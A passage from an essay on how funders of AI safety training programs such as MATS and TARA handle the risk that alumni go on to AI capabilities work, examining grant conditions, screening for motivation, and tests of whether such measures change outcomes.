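| Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures | $4,042,029 | $20,011,710 |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | none |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | none | $289,000 |
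| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| Others | $114,000 | $130,294 |
| Total | $6,248,394 | $20,891,404 |

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied 96% of the cash in 2025. Their share in 2024 looks lower, at 65%, but the table leaves out the grant to AI Safety Support. Also, Open Philanthropy had earlier given the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative $2,641,368 for MATS, so some of the initiative's money probably came from the same source.

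The Long-Term Future Fund isn't on the list. It has mattered more to alumni, some of whom lived on its grants while doing independent research. AI companies give MATS computing credits and software, including $120,000 worth of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access from OpenAI in March 2026. These gifts are small, and the companies have no obvious reason to ask MATS to send them fewer engineers. Coefficient Giving is the only funder that might make MATS produce evidence about spillover.

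### What the calls for applications ask

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* is an open call that covers fellowships, courses and bootcamps. Part of its stated aim is "increasing the number of careers devoted to these problems". Coefficient Giving doesn't mention in the call that graduates might do capabilities work, nor does it ask programs to track their alumni. Staff may well raise both subjects with applicants in private.

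Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which also covered training and closed in January 2026, went a little further by listing "project risks" among its criteria. Applicants should identify the important ways their project could fail or do harm, and show that they can tell large risks from small ones. Spillover would be an obvious risk for a training program to name. However, applicants are judged on whether they are aware of a risk and have a sensible plan for it, so they can do well by writing a good paragraph. Coefficient Giving concentrates on other criteria at the first stage and examines risks more closely only in full applications.

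An outsider can't tell whether Coefficient Giving has ever refused or reduced a grant because of spillover. For the governance call, it didn't plan to give feedback on most initial applications, so even a rejected applicant might never have learned why.

### The Buterin fellowship's condition

One funder, the Future of Life Institute, does attach a condition to fellows' later jobs. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes the Vitalik Buterin fellowship, which pays tuition and, in the United States, Britain and Canada, $40,000 a year for five years of a PhD. Fellows must agree to donate half their gross pay, including stock, if they join certain AI companies within two years of finishing. The condition covers companies that are racing to build human-level or smarter AI and not pushing for strong binding regulation, and the institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

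The condition also applies to safety teams, because the institute thinks that working for these companies in any role does more harm than good. Applying it to every role avoids the argument about which lab jobs count as capabilities work. A fellow who earned $400,000 a year at one of these companies would owe $200,000 after one year, as much as the whole five-year stipend.

The drawback is that the condition treats a researcher who wants to test a lab's newest model for deception the same as one who wants to make it faster. A strong student who hopes to test for deception may apply for other funding, while a fellow who wants to make models faster can spend two years as a postdoc and then join a lab without having to donate. The institute hasn't reported whether any fellow has had to donate. It won't take applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the program, and it hasn't linked the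 pause to the condition.

### Kidd as a funder

Manifund, an online charitable funding platform, gives "regrantors" such as Kidd a budget to spend on projects they choose. In late 2024 Kidd funded the launch of the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a weekend version of ARENA's course for Australians who couldn't take a month off to study in London. The organizer, Yanni, received $14,901, enough for about 25 participants.

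In his public note on the grant, Kidd wrote that alumni of any program that trains machine learning engineers might work on capabilities instead of safety, so it was important to "select for value alignment in applicants, as well as technical skill". He didn't say how Yanni should judge applicants' values, or what would happen if the course misjudged them. He was more specific about room costs, which are much easier to check than motives, and expected Yanni to return $3,419 if the course found free space.

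Kidd's statement on spillover is about the clearest that a funder has publicly attached to a training grant. Manifund claims that its regrants come with more detail than those of any other AI safety grantmaker, so it is the most likely place to find such statements.

Kidd also co-leads MATS, which raises money on similar grounds. On its Manifund fundraising page, MATS promises donors that it will find and develop people with "strong research ability, value alignment, and epistemics". Kidd had been recommending interviews about motivation since the collapse of FTX, when he had no grant to justify, so MATS's fundraising doesn't make his advice to TARA insincere. But he was poorly placed to demand proof from a weekend course when MATS had no such proof itself.

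Kidd is open about such conflicts. When he helped fund a public analysis of AI safety organizations' impact, he noted that the success of projects he supports probably affects whether he stays a regrantor. He asked the analyst to publish the key results in a database, where other people could spot discrepancies. This request is a better safeguard than advice about values because outsiders can see whether the analyst followed it.

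Even an expert funder may check little. In another grant, Kidd gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helps academics from other fields move into AI safety, and wrote that he hadn't examined how it selected applicants. He urged PIBBSS to publish its selection process and ask for comments. Few people know more than Kidd about choosing fellows, so a generalist funder with forty applications to read will probably check less.

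### How reassurance comes apart from effect

Programs write most of their own impact reports, and they start with good news. On its fundraising page, MATS lists alumni hired by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its successes, but doesn't say which teams they joined. In a section on what could go wrong, MATS repeats its answers from a 2023 forum post to worries about scarce jobs and overly deferential newcomers. It leaves out the worry about capabilities work, which it also answered in that post, perhaps because donors weren't asking about it.

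Funders also tend to see the gross share, not the net effect. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the people it can turn into research leads fastest, not the people for whom the program would make the biggest difference. He had good reason, because the field is short of mentors and research leads can supervise others. But many of these people would have done well in safety anyway, so selecting them improves the gross share more than the net effect. Kidd said that MATS had studied its results for years and that the counterfactuals were still hard to see.

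Funders may give measures that are easy to describe more credit than they deserve. A program can say in one line of a grant report that it interviews every finalist about their motives. The choice of mentors probably affects fellows' careers more, but it's hard to explain briefly why one set of mentors should lead to less capabilities work than another.

Funders who look mainly for big successes are even less likely to notice spillover. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* says that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove a program's value. Its example is Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four regrantors, including Kidd. Timaeus later merged with another organization and received $160 million, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made. A success of that size could justify many failed grants, but a funder who looks only at successes won't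 notice if a few alumni do enormous harm, as Habryka feared.

Programs also learn what funders like. Kidd told Haimes that from the start he tried to understand how Open Philanthropy made its decisions and to copy its method. Haimes called this a red flag, or maybe an orange one, and Kidd rejected the suggestion that MATS picked its mentors to suit its funding. Even on Kidd's account, a program that studies its main funder so closely would soon notice if that funder began asking about spillover, and it might respond by changing whom it admits or only by writing a better answer.

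### Four tests

A funder could ask four questions about any measure that is supposed to limit spillover:

1. Does it change who is admitted, or what they do?
2. Does it cost the program something?
3. Has anyone checked it against alumni's later careers?
4. Would a bad result alter a decision?

ARENA and MATS both say, in some form, that they select applicants for motivation. Staff could check whether this changes who gets in by listing whom they would have admitted on skill alone and comparing that list with the people they admitted. ARENA hasn't published such a comparison, and in MATS's summer 2026 round, motivation counted mainly where individual mentors chose to consider it.

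Suppose the comparison showed that considering applicants' motivation had changed who got 5 of 34 places, and that the people turned away had a 20% chance of going into capabilities work, against 5% for those who replaced them. The program would then expect 5 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.75 fewer alumni in capabilities jobs. The net reduction in people doing capabilities work would probably be smaller, since the rejected applicants may take those jobs anyway.

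Any program can easily say that motivation matters, so a funder should ask what the program gave up to screen for it. A program that does screen for motivation will sometimes reject the best programmer in the round, and the round's papers may be weaker as a result. Staff who accept this presumably believe in the screen, though they could still be rejecting the wrong people. The Buterin condition is better evidence of that belief than lower stipends are, because it may drive away students the institute would like to fund, while lower stipends save the program money.

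MATS has tested its motivation score only against mentors' choices, so there is no evidence yet that the statement holds for later careers. At a minimum, a program could keep each applicant's score and compare it with the applicant's career three years later.

It is also hard to name a funding decision that data on alumni careers would change. Coefficient Giving doesn't say in either of its calls what share of alumni in capabilities work would be a concern, and neither does Kidd in the note on TARA. In its governance call, Coefficient Giving said that a first grant usually lasts one or two years, after which it considers renewal in light of further evidence. If careers take about three years to settle, it has to decide on renewal before then, based on publications and first jobs. It could instead hold back part of a later grant until the first cohort's careers are known.

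A simple cutoff would be a mistake, though. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding programs with more than 10% of alumni in capabilities jobs, programs would have a reason to turn away undecided applicants, whose careers they might have changed, and to classify doubtful jobs as safety work. It would be better to compare fellows with waitlisted applicants. If the fellows did more capabilities work, a funder would have good grounds to pay for fewer places, or at least to ask for different mentors.

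So the claim, as programs usually make it, doesn't clearly pass any of the four tests. Selecting for motivation may still work, but a funder has little reason to give a program more money for making the claim.

### The case for untested measures

Someone running a small course could fairly reply that this asks too much. Interviewers already talk to the finalists, and a question about career plans takes five minutes, so the course loses very little even if the question keeps out nobody. It is worth asking if it keeps out one person every few years who wanted the course only as a way onto a model-training team. Employers check references for much the same reason, and few have run a trial to see whether it helps.

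Most courses also have far too few participants and too little money for a trial, which would need about 750 people in each group. At TARA's cost of $459 to $596 per participant, training 750 people would cost between $344,000 and $447,000, up to thirty times Kidd's grant, and tracking their careers would add to that. TARA would learn little even from an honest count of alumni in capabilities work. If each participant had a 5% chance of going into such work, a course of 25 would have a 28% chance (0.95 to the power of 25) of producing no such alumni. Its organizers might then credit their screening even if it had no effect.

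The reply's last point is that funders' questions may have led programs to adopt the screens in the first place. Kidd wrote his note before TARA had taught anyone, when a sentence about values could still affect whom it admitted. If funders had never cared, a new course might have taken the applicants with the best test scores. Kidd's account of studying Open Philanthropy's decisions also suggests that programs respond to what funders want. This is plausible, but public criticism would explain the history of MATS at least as well, since MATS set out its barriers to entry in answer to critics on a forum. If programs do respond so readily to funders, it matters a great deal what funders accept as an answer.

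The reply seems right about TARA but much weaker about MATS. One percent of the cash MATS received in 2025 is about $209,000, which should easily cover a search like Clay's, so MATS can afford to find out whether its motivation screen works.

Coefficient Giving could also commission the study itself. It has funded MATS, BlueDot's courses and ML4Good's bootcamps, so it could have one outside team apply the same definition of capabilities work to all of them, and the programs would no longer be evaluating themselves. But it would have to want to know the results. Its capacity-building staff have recommended these grants for years, and a bad result would reflect on them as well as on the programs. The funder and the programs would find the results harder to ignore if the evaluator had promised in advance to publish them.
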